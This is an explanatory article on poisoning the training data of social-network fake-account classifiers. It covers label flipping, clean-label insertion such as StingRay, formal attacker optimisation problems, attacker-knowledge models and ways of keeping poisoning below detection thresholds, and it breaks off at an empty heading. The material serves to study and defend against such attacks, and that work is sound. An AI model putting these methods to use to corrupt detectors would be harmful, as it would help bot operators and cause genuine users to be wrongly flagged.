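# Poisoning the training set of a fake-account classifier: the threat model and the evidence for it

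## How fake-account classifiers learn, and where poisoning enters

A fake-account classifier is a program that sorts a social network's accounts into fake and genuine. Social networks use these programs because people create fake accounts in bulk to spread spam and scams, sell followers, and make opinions look more popular than they are. Many of these accounts are bots, which are controlled wholly or partly by software, and most published research concerns bot detectors, one kind of fake-account classifier. Facebook announced that it had removed 1.5 billion fake accounts over six months in 2018. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a very low miss rate could leave millions in place.

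A fake-account classifier usually learns at least some of its rules from a training set, a collection of past accounts that are each marked fake or genuine. A learning algorithm finds patterns in this set that separate the two groups. Anyone who can alter the training set can alter the classifier, and doing so to cause errors is called poisoning.

### From a profile to a decision

A classifier works on numbers, so the first step is to turn each account into a list of numbers called features. In an invented example, a scam operator uses software to run the account lena_0417. It is 400 days old, has 130 followers, follows 1,900 accounts, has posted 10,400 times and has liked 520 posts. Some features are raw counts like these, and others are rates or ratios. The account follows 14.6 accounts for every follower it has, posts 26 times a day, and posts 20 times for every like.

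Those values are close to the average for a bot, at least on older Twitter data. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared 1,387 human accounts with 1,045 bots. The bots averaged 25.7 posts a day against 4.8 for the humans, and followed 14.6 accounts per follower against 1.5. But both groups vary widely (the standard deviation of the bots' posting rate is 141 posts a day), so no single feature is enough to identify a bot.

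Classifiers also draw features from the language of an account's posts. Botometer, a bot detector that researchers at Indiana University opened to the public in 2014, counts verbs, nouns and adjectives, among other things, according to *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). Other features come from an account's links to other accounts. Yang and colleagues give the example of an account whose profile gives US Eastern time while most of its followers are on Moscow time, which looks suspicious. Botometer uses over 1,000 features in all. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook's system uses more than 20,000 per account. Many of these are drawn from the account's neighbours, because an operator controls how many friend requests a fake account sends but not how many its friends send.

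Each list of features in the training set is labelled fake or genuine. The labels come from human annotators, trap accounts and automated rules, and some are wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed operational definition of a social bot and that even experienced people cannot easily classify some accounts.

Training then fits a model to the labelled records. Botometer uses a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether the account follows more than ten others for each follower it has. The algorithm picks the questions that best separate fake records from genuine ones. The trees differ because the algorithm builds each from a different random sample of the data. An account's score is the share of trees that classify it as fake. The forest in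 *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) had 100 trees, so if 83 of them classify lena_0417 as fake, its score is 0.83.

People choose the threshold above which a score counts as fake. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), a study of partisan bots on Twitter, lowered it from the usual 0.5 to 0.3, partly because Botometer's developers had recalibrated the scores and partly because bots had grown more sophisticated. An account that scores 0.4 is classified as genuine at the 0.5 threshold and fake at 0.3, while lena_0417 is classified as fake at both.

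### Two kinds of error

By convention, the fake class is the positive one, so a false positive is a genuine account that the model classifies as fake, and a false negative is a fake account that it classifies as genuine. The table gives invented results for 100 accounts, 10 of them fake. The share of fake accounts, called the base rate, is therefore 10%, which is within the estimate of 9–15% of active Twitter accounts that Yang and colleagues cite.

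| | Classified as fake | Classified as genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Genuine accounts | 9 (false positives) | 81 (true negatives) | 90 |

The false positive rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%, and the false negative rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Accuracy, the share of all accounts classified correctly, is 89%. Accuracy can be misleading when fakes are rare. More than half of the 17 accounts that the model flags belong to genuine users, and a program that called all 100 accounts genuine would have a higher accuracy, 90%, while catching no fakes.

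A false positive harms the owner of a genuine account, who may lose posts, contacts or access. The harm begins only when the platform acts on the classification, as *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) observes, and most detection research ignores this step. Xu and colleagues note that because abusive accounts are rare, even a modest loss of precision (the share of flagged accounts that are abusive) would lead a network to act against many innocent users.

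False negatives harm other people, such as users who encounter scams and advertisers who pay celebrities to reach followers who do not exist. Yang and colleagues surveyed 731 visitors to the Botometer website in 2018 and found that occasional users worried more about false positives and frequent users more about false negatives.

### Why detectors need retraining

A classifier trained on old fake accounts tends to miss newer ones, because operators change their accounts to evade it. The first version of Botometer, in 2014, learned from one collection of accounts, and the 2018 version learned from seven. One of the seven contained 529 accounts that came from user feedback and that one of the developers labelled by hand. Keeping up requires people to annotate new classes of bots as they appear, which *Social Bots* (2023) describes as "overwhelmingly expensive".

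La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, measured how detectors perform without retraining, using data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social platform with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots learned by trial and error, with rewards for gaining followers and shifting opinion and penalties when the platform's detector suspended them. Ten ready-made detector set-ups, none adjusted to these bots, reached between 38.5% and 55.8% accuracy. One classified every account as a bot and was right 51.3% of the time, which implies that bots made up about half the accounts in the comparison, although they were only 80 of the 305 on the platform. The detectors therefore did about as well as random guessing. After retraining on accounts from the experiment, a random forest's accuracy rose from 47.4%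 to 71.9%.

The same researchers then retrained detectors each day, using participants' bot reports as labels. For one detector, the gain in F1 (a measure that combines precision with the share of bots caught) reached 20% on the fourth day, after losses on the second and third. La Gatta and colleagues recommend that platforms retrain detectors this way, giving more weight to reports from people who have been right before.

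If reports become labels, anyone who files reports can poison the training set, and each round of retraining gives them another chance. The reports in the experiment were unreliable even without an attacker. More than half of the 30 accounts that participants reported exactly once were genuine. Weighting reporters by their accuracy helps with honest mistakes, but it may help less against someone who files accurate reports for a while to gain a higher weight.

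Classifiers need fresh data even more now that some fake accounts run on large language models. In 2023 the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* described over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and reply to one another. Their coordination makes them detectable, but software for recognising machine-written text could not tell them from people. Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers behind Botometer, wrote in Salon in February 2026 that Botometer had also failed to detect them, and that his team had found the network only because careless programmers let through posts in which ChatGPT refused a request. He added that researchers no longer have access to the platform data needed to monitor such accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) also reports that leading detectors perform notably worse on bots of this kind.

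It is less clear how far things have gone beyond that. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that coordinate on their own and imitate human social behaviour. Menczer believes such tactics are already in use, but the evidence he describes is the 2023 network and a simulation. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that the components exist, but that nobody has yet proven wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms.

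### Changing the account or changing the training data

Suppose the operator wants lena_0417 to pass as genuine. One approach, called evasion, is to change the account and leave the classifier alone. The operator posts less often, has a language model rewrite the posts, and unfollows 1,700 accounts, which lowers the ratio of accounts followed to followers from 14.6 to 1.5. Some of the 83 trees that classified the account as fake now classify it as genuine, and the score may drop below the threshold. Because the model is unchanged, it still classifies every account the operator has not changed as it did before.

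Katyal tested evasion by editing the text of bots' posts so that they had about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts. For a classifier that used only text features, the chance of ranking a random bot above a random human fell from 84% to 79%. The performance of a classifier that used account age, follower counts and similar history barely changed. The edits followed fixed rules, and edits by a language model would probably have hurt the text classifier more. The history features have limits too, because operators can buy old accounts or let new ones age.

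Poisoning leaves lena_0417 exactly as it is and changes the records from which the next model learns. It comes in two forms.

In label flipping, the attacker changes the label of an existing record. If lena_0417 is in the training set as a fake, the attacker changes "fake" to "genuine" and leaves the rest of the record alone, including its 130 followers and 1,900 accounts followed. One such change among thousands of records would usually do little, so the attacker also flips the labels of many similar accounts. The next time the classifier is trained, a high ratio of accounts followed to followers separates the classes less well, and fewer trees will classify lena_0417 as fake. Flipping genuine records to "fake" produces false positives instead.

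In insertion, the attacker adds records. The operator might create 50 accounts much like lena_0417 and get them into the training set labeled as genuine. The original record keeps its correct label, but the new ones outnumber it.

An attacker who inserts accounts does not always control their labels. If the defender labels each record carefully by hand, the 50 new accounts will probably be labeled fake, but an attack is still possible. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the example of an attacker who sends a spam filter junk messages padded with ordinary words. The filter trains on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, and begins to block ordinary mail. The equivalent here would be a batch of bots that behave like birdwatchers or football fans. The defender would correctly label them fake, and the retrained classifier would begin to flag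 real birdwatchers and football fans.

In this field, "data poisoning" can also mean adding attack examples to a dataset to test a bot detector. *Adversarial Botometer* (Najari, Rafiei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way, with the hope of building stronger detectors. In one version, the researchers move posts by humans into the bot class to represent bots that copy human writing. This looks like label flipping, but the researchers control both the data and the detector, and they examine how well the detector recognises the added examples. They do not examine how many errors on other accounts an outsider could cause with a given number of changes, so their results provide little evidence about the threat model here.

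### Indiscriminate and targeted attacks

Well before anyone applied these ideas to fake accounts, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on filters by which error the attacker wants and how broad the target is. An availability attack stops normal use of a system, usually through false positives, while an integrity attack gets harmful items past the filter as false negatives. Either kind can be targeted, aimed at one item or a few, or indiscriminate, aimed at a broad class of items.

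In their example of a poisoning attack on integrity, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends a harmless message made of the same words in another order. A filter that only counts words will accept the pitch once it has learned to accept the harmless message. The attack works only if the filter retrains on the harmless message before the campaign starts.

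A targeted attack on integrity would get the fake account lena_0417 past the classifier and leave its other classifications mostly unchanged, so the attack might not show up in overall accuracy. An indiscriminate attack on availability would make the classifier flag genuine users across the network until the platform stopped trusting it and perhaps switched it off.

The threat model studied here assumes an indiscriminate attacker. In a 2020 paper that tested poisoning on Twitter data, this attacker wants to increase both false positives and false negatives while changing as few training records as possible. These aims conflict, because more changes can do more damage but also take more work and are easier to notice. The defender wants to classify as many new accounts correctly as possible, even if some of the training records have been poisoned.

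## The threat model in formal terms

The attacker's two aims conflict, so the threat model does not yet define a best attack. Researchers have resolved this trade-off in three ways, which are easiest to compare in symbols.

Let D be the original training set of n records. Each record is a pair (x, y), where x is an account's list of features and y is its label, fake or genuine. The learner A is the entire training procedure, and A(D) is the classifier it produces from D. The attacker replaces D with an altered set D′, and the defender unknowingly trains A(D′). The size of the alteration, d(D, D′), is for now the number of records the attacker changes or adds. The resulting classifier's error, R(A(D′)), is the share of accounts it misclassifies in a test set the attacker has not touched. When training involves chance, as it does for a random forest, R is an average over many runs.

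The defender may be unable to measure R. Developers usually set aside part of their labelled data for testing, so an attacker who alters labels before that split alters test labels too. If lena_0417 ends up in the test set with the label "genuine", the defender will score a classifier that calls it genuine as correct, even though that answer is an error under R.

### Three versions of the attacker's problem

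The fixed-budget problem gives the attacker k changes and looks for the most damage they can do:

maximise R(A(D′)), subject to d(D, D′) ≤ k

The damage-target problem names an error r and looks for the smallest alteration that reaches it:

minimise d(D, D′), subject to R(A(D′)) ≥ r

The weighted problem fixes neither number and puts a price on changes:

maximise R(A(D′)) − λ · d(D, D′)

Here λ is the extra error that one more change must bring before the attacker thinks it worth making.

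The weighted problem is a special case of the general poisoning framework in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015). The attacker in this framework minimises the sum of a "risk" and an "effort". The risk is any quantity that is low when the learned model suits the attacker, so for an indiscriminate attacker it can be −R. An attacker who wants a particular model would use the learned model's distance from it. The framework also allows a hard limit on the number of changed records, so it covers the fixed-budget problem too.

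The idea grew out of research on teaching. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, describes a teacher who looks for the smallest training set from which a student will learn exactly the intended model. The damage-target problem is similar, except that an attacker replaces the well-meaning teacher and counts only the altered records instead of the whole training set.

Some invented numbers show how the three problems relate. Suppose that, for a training set of 10,000 records, the best possible attack at each budget produces these errors:

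| Records changed | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean test data | 10% | 11% | 13% | 20% | 22% | 23% |

The graph of this relationship is a security evaluation curve, with the number of changes on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis. In the fixed-budget problem, the number of changes is known and the error is read from the curve, so a budget of 200 changes gives an error of 13%. The damage-target problem is the reverse, and a target error of 20% requires 300 changes. Both problems can therefore be solved by measuring the curve at enough budgets.

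Solutions to the weighted problem also lie on the curve, but they can skip some of its points. If the penalty is 3 points of error per hundred changes, the attacker makes 300 changes, which add 10 points of error for a penalty of 9. If the penalty is 4 points, the attacker does nothing. No penalty leads to 100 or 200 changes, because the first 200 add only 1.5 points per hundred and the next hundred add 7, so anyone willing to make 200 changes would go on to 300. An attacker with access to exactly 200 records would still change all 200, and a defender who studied only the weighted problem would miss that attack.

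The curve in the table describes the best possible attack, which experimenters rarely find. A curve measured with another attack, such as random label flips, will usually lie lower. The measured curve therefore gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do with a given number of changes. It also gives a number of changes sufficient for a given amount of damage, though a better attack may need fewer. An upper bound on the damage any attack could do has to come from a proof.

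*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Fake Twitter Account Detection* (Kantartopoulos, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2020), which states the attacker's two aims for fake accounts, uses two of the three versions without distinguishing them. It describes an attacker with a fixed budget, who stays within a "poisoning threshold" and reduces accuracy as far as possible. Its relabelling procedure instead uses a damage target, raising the threshold until accuracy falls below 60%. Because the procedure chooses which labels to flip at random, the threshold at which it stops is an upper limit on what an attacker needs to reach that target.

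### Training inside the attacker's problem

All three problems are hard because they contain A(D′). The attacker chooses the data, but the damage depends on the model the learner fits to it, and fitting that model is itself an optimisation problem. This makes all three problems bilevel, meaning that each has another problem nested inside it. In the upper level the attacker searches over training sets, and in the lower level the learner searches over models.

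Trying every possible D′, retraining, and measuring the error each time is impractical, because with 10,000 records and 100 flips there are about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ sets to try. Mei and Zhu note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in reasonable time as they grow.

Their workaround applies to learners such as logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and finds the weights that minimise a smooth, bowl-shaped measure of misfit. The slope is zero at the bottom of the bowl, so the attacker can replace the training step with an equation that sets the slope to zero, which leaves a single-level problem. The attacker can also use the equation to calculate how the learned weights would shift if one feature of one record changed slightly. The attacker then moves the features a little in the most useful direction, retrains, and repeats.

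Mei and Zhu tried this on 4,601 emails, aiming to make a spam filter ignore the word "credit". They measured effort by the size of the changes to the features. The optimised attack took an effort of 232, compared with 390 for erasing the word from every email. In a second test, on 1,600 wines, they aimed to make alcohol look like the only thing that mattered for quality. The optimised attack took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a cruder one.

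The method does not apply directly to the attacks in this threat model. A label is either "fake" or "genuine" and cannot change by a small amount, and Mei and Zhu left label changes for later work. The method also requires a learner with a smooth, bowl-shaped objective, which a random forest like Botometer's lacks because it is built from yes-or-no questions.

*Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) covers label flipping. The attacker picks a target classifier in advance, which avoids the inner problem, so no retraining is needed during the search. For each record, the attacker calculates the gain, which is how much better the target would fit the data if that record's label were flipped. Each flip also has a cost, and the attacker looks for the set of flips with the largest total gain whose total cost stays within a budget L.

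This is the knapsack problem, in which a thief fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable goods. It is still NP-hard, but repeatedly choosing the record with the most gain per unit of cost guarantees at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible total gain. On 699 breast-cancer records, with random costs between 1 and 10 per flip, this rule raised the total gain quickly, while random flips lowered it.

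However, the guarantee covers the gain, which is only a proxy for damage. Mei and Zhu acknowledge that flipping these labels pushes the learner toward the target classifier but does not ensure that it gets there. An attacker could achieve 39% of the best gain and do more or less than 39% of the greatest damage.

### What counts as one change

So far d(D, D′) has been the number of records changed or added. Each way of measuring the distance between the datasets corresponds to a somewhat different attacker, and the best attack under one measure can be a needlessly large change under another.

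Label flips are the simplest to count, since each record either keeps its label or gets the other one. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies how badly an attacker who controls a small fraction of the data can degrade a model by changing only labels. Insertions are equally easy to count. An attacker might also delete records, such as those of every caught member of one bot network.

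Measuring attacks that mix these forms requires a common unit. Mei and Zhu suggest counting the items that appear in only one of the two sets. Under that rule, inserting lena_0417 with the label "genuine" counts as one change. Flipping the label of an existing record counts as two, because the old record disappears and a new one replaces it. A limit of 100 therefore allows 100 insertions or 50 flips, so it helps to check how each study counts changes before comparing two studies.

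If the attacker can edit features, counting the altered records doesn't measure how much each one changed. Mei and Zhu illustrate this with the number of days each year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 values falls by 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming, and the attacker wants to make the line flat. If effort is measured as the sum of the squared changes, the attack requiring the least effort alters nearly every value, whereas with the sum of the absolute changes it makes a single large change, to the last year's value.

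The rounded slope implies that the attack on all the years changes each one by at most about 5 days, while the attack on a single year adds about 170 days to it. The single-year attack changes far fewer records, but an analyst would spot it at a glance.

Attacks can also be ranked by cost. Mei and Zhu let each label flip have its own cost, which can represent the attacker's work or the risk of discovery. For fake accounts, these costs could vary widely. If a new account cost 10 cents and an old one with followers cost 5 dollars (both prices are invented), 500 dollars would pay for inserting 5,000 new accounts or 100 old ones. An attacker who has broken into the label database might flip 5,000 labels with the same effort as 100.

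Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, note that injecting records can be expensive when it requires a network of bots to post fake tweets, and they cap the number of poisoned records in each experiment. For an Android malware detector the cap was 425 apps, which they put at 0.5% of the training set. For a system that predicts data breaches it was 50 organisations, over 4% of a training set of about 1,150. The number of poisoned records better reflects the attacker's costs. The share is probably a better guide to the effect, since the same number of poisoned records has less influence among more honest ones.

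A share also needs a stated denominator. Adding 1,000 records to 10,000 is 10% of the original set and 9.1% of the enlarged one. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) flips 10% and then 20% of the labels in each class. If only 500 of 10,000 records are fake, flipping 10% of the fakes alone changes 50 labels, or 0.5% of the whole set. When a platform retrains on a fresh batch each time, as in one scenario that Kantartopoulos and colleagues test, a budget per batch can add up to a large total.

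### Staying undetected as a limit on the budget

Kantartopoulos and colleagues assume that the defender can tell when the poisoned share of the training set exceeds some threshold. If that threshold is τ records, the attacker must keep d(D, D′) ≤ τ to stay undetected. The attacker's effective budget is then the smaller of τ and the number of changes the attacker has the resources to make.

The conversion does not require such a sharp threshold. If each additional change makes discovery more likely, the risk an attacker will accept sets a maximum number of changes. For example, an audit of the labels is more likely to find a poisoned record when the training set contains more poisoned records.

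A single cap treats all changes as equally visible, but the frozen lake example shows that some are easier to notice than others. Suciu and colleagues therefore combine several limits. Their attacker discards any poisoned record that would noticeably harm the classifier by itself, and abandons the attack if overall performance would fall too far. They measure the fall by dividing the poisoned classifier's performance by the clean one's, so a drop in F1 from 94% to 90% gives a ratio of 0.96.

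An indiscriminate attacker cannot accept that second limit, because the aim is to lower overall performance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) notes that defenders can usually detect such attacks by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy and precision. Some of the harm is already done by then. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), adds that a defender who notices abnormal test errors has already used computing resources on the training run, so label flipping can be used to waste those resources.

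A fall in performance is also easier to notice than to explain. Facebook asks suspected fake accounts to pass challenges, such as confirming a phone number. In *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (2020), Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues at Facebook describe a model for judging which of the accounts that passed were real. The precision of its "benign" verdicts fell from 76% to 25% in three months, which they traced to one signal that had stopped separating fake accounts from real ones. The model was a fixed decision tree that nobody retrained, so poisoning during those months could not have caused the fall. A platform used to such swings could easily mistake the effects of poisoning for another change in the fake accounts.

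### What the attacker knows and can touch

A budget says how much the attacker may change, but not whether the attacker knows which changes are worth making. Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give their model the name FAIL:

- Feature knowledge is the set of features that the attacker can read. The operator of lena_0417 can see its follower count but probably not the features that a platform computes from the behaviour of its neighbours.
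- Algorithm knowledge covers the type of learner, the way the defender trains it, and its parameters. An attacker who does not know them has to practise on a substitute.
- Instance knowledge is the set of training records that the attacker has. Research datasets are often public, while a platform's own labels usually are not.
- Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can modify. The operator can change how often the account posts within a day, but can make it older only by waiting.

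Incomplete knowledge can leave an attacker overconfident. Suciu and colleagues tested this with an evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. With full knowledge, the attack worked 80% of the time. They then had the attacker practise on a substitute trained on cropped images, which hid some of the features. In two versions of this test, the attack fooled the substitute in 67% and 86% of attempts, but the real classifier in only 3% and 7%. These figures are for evasion and do not apply directly to poisoning, but a poisoner who practises on a substitute faces the same difficulty.

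The same researchers built StingRay, a targeted poisoning attack for an attacker who can insert records but cannot choose their labels. To get one malicious app past a malware detector, StingRay takes harmless apps that resemble it and copies a few of the malicious app's features into each (10 in this experiment). It discards any altered app that would visibly harm the detector by itself, and continues until the detector misjudges the malicious app or the budget runs out. The altered apps are still harmless, so they should be labeled "benign", and the detector learns to associate the copied features with benign apps.

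Suciu and colleagues tested the labelling step by building such apps and submitting them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Of 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal rated benign, 10,536 (89%) were also rated benign. An attacker therefore does not need to control the labels if the labelling process is predictable enough. A bot operator could try the same with accounts that behave well and share a few traits with the accounts the operator wants to protect. But annotators who check an account's history may be harder to get past than an antivirus scan.

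In another experiment, the attacker could only alter existing training records. The target was a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from tweets about them. Its records come from public databases, so the attacker could not add any. Instead, the attacker tweeted about vulnerabilities already in the training set, which changed their features but left their labels correct. The closest parallel for fake accounts would be an operator who has thousands of bots follow genuine users, in the hope that some of those users are in the training set.

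FAIL has no dimension for labels, because Suciu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control them. Label flipping is almost the reverse case, since the attacker controls labels but has no leverage. NIST's taxonomy covers control over labels with a capability called "label limit", which separates ordinary poisoning from clean-label poisoning, in which someone else assigns the labels.

In NIST's terms, the attacker studied here has training data control and carries out availability poisoning, which degrades the model across all accounts. Barreno and colleagues linked "availability" mainly to false positives, but NIST also uses it for an attack that causes false negatives by making an industrial control system's detector miss real intrusions. For poisoning, NIST reserves "integrity" for attacks that change the outcome for a small set of chosen cases.

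NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system and its data, black-box attackers have little or none, and gray-box attackers, for which NIST cites FAIL, are in between. White-box attackers are seldom realistic, and the main reason to study them is to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" can mislead when an attacker doesn't use knowledge of the system to plan the attack. Kantartopoulos and colleagues call their attack white-box, but their attacker flips labels at random and uses knowledge of the system only to check how far accuracy has fallen. Aryal and colleagues also flip labels at random, but they call their attack black-box. Neither experiment measures the worst case, in which the attacker uses full knowledge to choose the most damaging records. NIST lists label flipping as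 a simple black-box strategy and warns that degrading a whole model this way may require poisoning a large percentage of records.

Estimates of the share of training data an attacker must control can differ even for one attack. NIST describes StingRay as requiring control of a large fraction of the training set, but its cap in the malware detector experiment was 0.5%. Some of the difference may come from whether the share is measured against the full dataset or a single update batch. In the image experiment, the cap was 64 pictures, a tiny part of the full dataset, but the attacker delivered them in update batches of 32, and in some settings every picture in a batch was poisoned.

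### Is accuracy the right goal for the defender?

The defender wants the learner A that minimizes the largest R(A(D′)) the attacker can cause within its budget. This may not be the learner that does best on clean data. A learner that scores 90% on clean data and 85% under attack is a better choice against this attacker than one that scores 92% and falls to 70%.

Mei and Zhu warn against assuming that existing "robust learning" methods solve this problem, because those methods assume the training data is clean and prepare for corrupted test data. A robust learner trained on poisoned data would guard only against further corruption.

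The choice of accuracy as the thing to protect deserves a closer look. Accuracy combines the two error rates according to how common fake accounts are:

accuracy = 1 − [base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The part in brackets is R. Suppose a network has 1,000,000 accounts, 50,000 of them fake, a base rate of 5%. Before the attack, the classifier misses 10% of the fakes and flags 1% of the genuine accounts. The table compares this unpoisoned classifier with two poisoned versions and with a program that labels every account genuine. Recall is the share of fakes that the classifier catches.

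| | Fakes missed | Genuine accounts flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5,000 | 9,500 | 98.55% | 82.6% | 90% |
| False negative rate raised to 50% | 25,000 | 9,500 | 96.55% | 72.5% | 50% |
| False positive rate raised to 3% | 5,000 | 28,500 | 96.65% | 61.2% | 90% |
| Every account called genuine | 50,000 | 0 | 95% | undefined | 0% |

An attack that raises the false negative rate from 10% to 50% lets 20,000 more fakes through and lowers accuracy by 2 points. An attack that raises the false positive rate from 1% to 3% flags 19,000 more real people and lowers accuracy by 1.9 points. A defender who watches only accuracy would rate these two attacks as about equally bad, even though they do different kinds of harm.

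At this base rate, a one-point rise in the false positive rate lowers accuracy as much as a 19-point rise in the false negative rate. An attacker whose only aim is to lower accuracy should therefore try to make the classifier flag genuine users. A bot operator who wants accounts to survive needs it to miss fakes, which would have little effect on accuracy. If the classifier missed every fake and still flagged 1% of genuine accounts, accuracy would fall by only 4.5 points.

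How much each error rate affects accuracy depends on the share of fake accounts in the test set. If half of the test accounts are fake, as in some research datasets, raising the false negative rate from 10% to 50% lowers accuracy by 20 points, while raising the false positive rate from 1% to 3% lowers it by only 1 point. The same poisoned classifier can therefore lose much more accuracy on a balanced test set than on a realistic one.

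It is also unclear whether one attack can serve both of the attacker's goals. Kantartopoulos and colleagues want to increase both false positives and false negatives, but their attack only relabels fake accounts as genuine, which should raise false negatives and may well reduce false positives. Mei and Zhu remark that a real attacker may want to increase only one kind of error. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a study of malware detectors, reports separate results for malicious files that pass as harmless and harmless files that the detector flags.

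One alternative to accuracy is to weight each error by the harm it does and minimise the total. If wrongly flagging a person is five times as bad as missing a fake, the rise in false positives in the table does far more harm than the rise in false negatives, and the order reverses if missing a fake is five times as bad. The weights are hard to choose. Kozlov and colleagues think that expressing user actions in money typically works only in narrow settings such as online sales. A single weight for all false positives is also too crude, since a user can recover from a request to confirm a phone number much more easily than from a deleted account.

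Precision and recall do not require prices, and they suit rare fakes better because neither counts the huge number of genuine accounts that any classifier labels correctly. Even so, Kozlov and colleagues estimate that a detector with 99% precision on a platform with billions of users would misidentify hundreds of thousands of people every day. That implies at least 20 million flags a day, whereas Facebook's 1.5 billion removals over six months average about 8 million a day. If the number of flags equalled the number of removals, 99% precision would still mean roughly 80,000 mistakes a day.

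High precision can also coexist with very poor detection. An earlier Facebook model flagged accounts only when they matched very reliable rules. Among accounts that had passed verification, it had 86% precision but only 6% recall, so it missed 94% of abusive accounts. Kozlov and colleagues report an F1 of 12% for this model, because F1 penalises such an imbalance. But F1, like accuracy, gives the two kinds of error fixed relative weights, and a platform may weigh them differently.

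A platform can also limit the false positive rate in advance and catch as many fakes as it can within that limit. At 1%, the network in the table would set its threshold to allow 9,500 wrongly flagged users and judge an attack by how far recall falls. To set the threshold, the platform needs a set of accounts that it knows to be genuine, and if the attacker has poisoned that set too, the real rate may be well above 1%. The limit also doesn't control which people the classifier flags. An attacker who trained the classifier to associate football fans with fake accounts could make football fans most of the 9,500 without changing the overall rate.

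## What theory says about the damage each change can do

An attack that ruins one learner may barely affect another. The easiest learner to analyse picks, from a fixed set of candidate models, the one that misclassifies the fewest training records. Few real systems do exactly this, because the search usually takes too long. But a short proof gives an upper limit on the harm an attacker can do to this learner, so it is a useful benchmark for others.

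### A learner that makes the fewest training mistakes

The model class is the set of models the learner can choose from. A very simple class contains, for each value of t, the rule "fake if the account follows more than t accounts per follower". Let h be the model in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the n original records, and let g be the model the learner picks after training on the poisoned set.

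Suppose the attacker flips k labels, a share η = k/n of the set.

1. Each flip changes a model's count of mistakes by one, so h makes at most k more mistakes on the poisoned set than on the original set.
2. The learner chose g, so g makes no more mistakes on the poisoned set than h does.
3. Putting the original labels back adds at most k mistakes to g's count.

On the original records, g therefore makes at most 2k more mistakes than h, and its error is at most 2η higher. If h makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 records and the attacker flips 200 labels, h and g each make at most 1,200 mistakes on the poisoned set. On the original records, g then makes at most 1,400 mistakes, an error of at most 14%, compared with 10% for h.

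If the attacker instead inserts k records, a share α = k/n of the original set, the third step changes.

1. The new records add at most k mistakes to h's count.
2. On the enlarged set, g makes no more mistakes than h.
3. Taking the new records out again cannot add to g's mistakes.

Therefore g makes at most k more mistakes than h on the original records, so its error is at most α higher. With 200 insertions, the error rises from 10% to at most 12%. A flip can do twice as much damage as an insertion because it removes a correct record as well as adding a wrong one. Mei and Zhu count a flip as two changes and an insertion as one, which fits this learner well.

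An attacker can reach the limit for flips, but only by choosing the right records. Suppose the best rule flags accounts whose ratio of accounts followed to followers is above 10. Raising the threshold to 15 would misclassify 400 more records, all of them fakes with ratios between 10 and 15. The attacker relabels as genuine the 201 of these with the highest ratios. The old rule then makes 1,201 mistakes on the poisoned set and the new one makes 1,199, so the learner switches to 15 and its error on the true labels becomes 14%. If the attacker instead relabelled the 201 with the lowest ratios, the learner would put its threshold just above them and miss only those 201 additional fakes, for an error of 12%.

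On the invented security evaluation curve used earlier, 300 changes raised the error from 10% to 20%. That exceeds the 16% limit for 300 flips, so the curve could only describe a different kind of learner.

Both limits apply to errors on the original training records, and a model's error on new accounts will differ by chance. If the learner chooses among a million candidate models using 10,000 independently drawn records, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its expected value) gives at least a 95% chance that every candidate's training error is within 3 percentage points of its true error. This gap can enter twice, once for g and once for h, so the total may exceed the effect of the poisoning. With a million records, the 3 points shrink to 0.3. The gap is larger for richer model classes. A forest of deep trees may fit every poisoned label, in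 which case its training error is a poor guide to its error on new accounts.

Honest labelling mistakes count against the same limit. If annotators mislabel 3% of records and an attacker flips another 2%, the learner's error on the true labels can be up to 10 percentage points higher than the best model's.

The limit also gives little protection when fakes are rare. If 500 of 10,000 records are fake, 100 flips could make the classifier miss up to 200 more of the fakes.

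### Malicious errors and nasty noise

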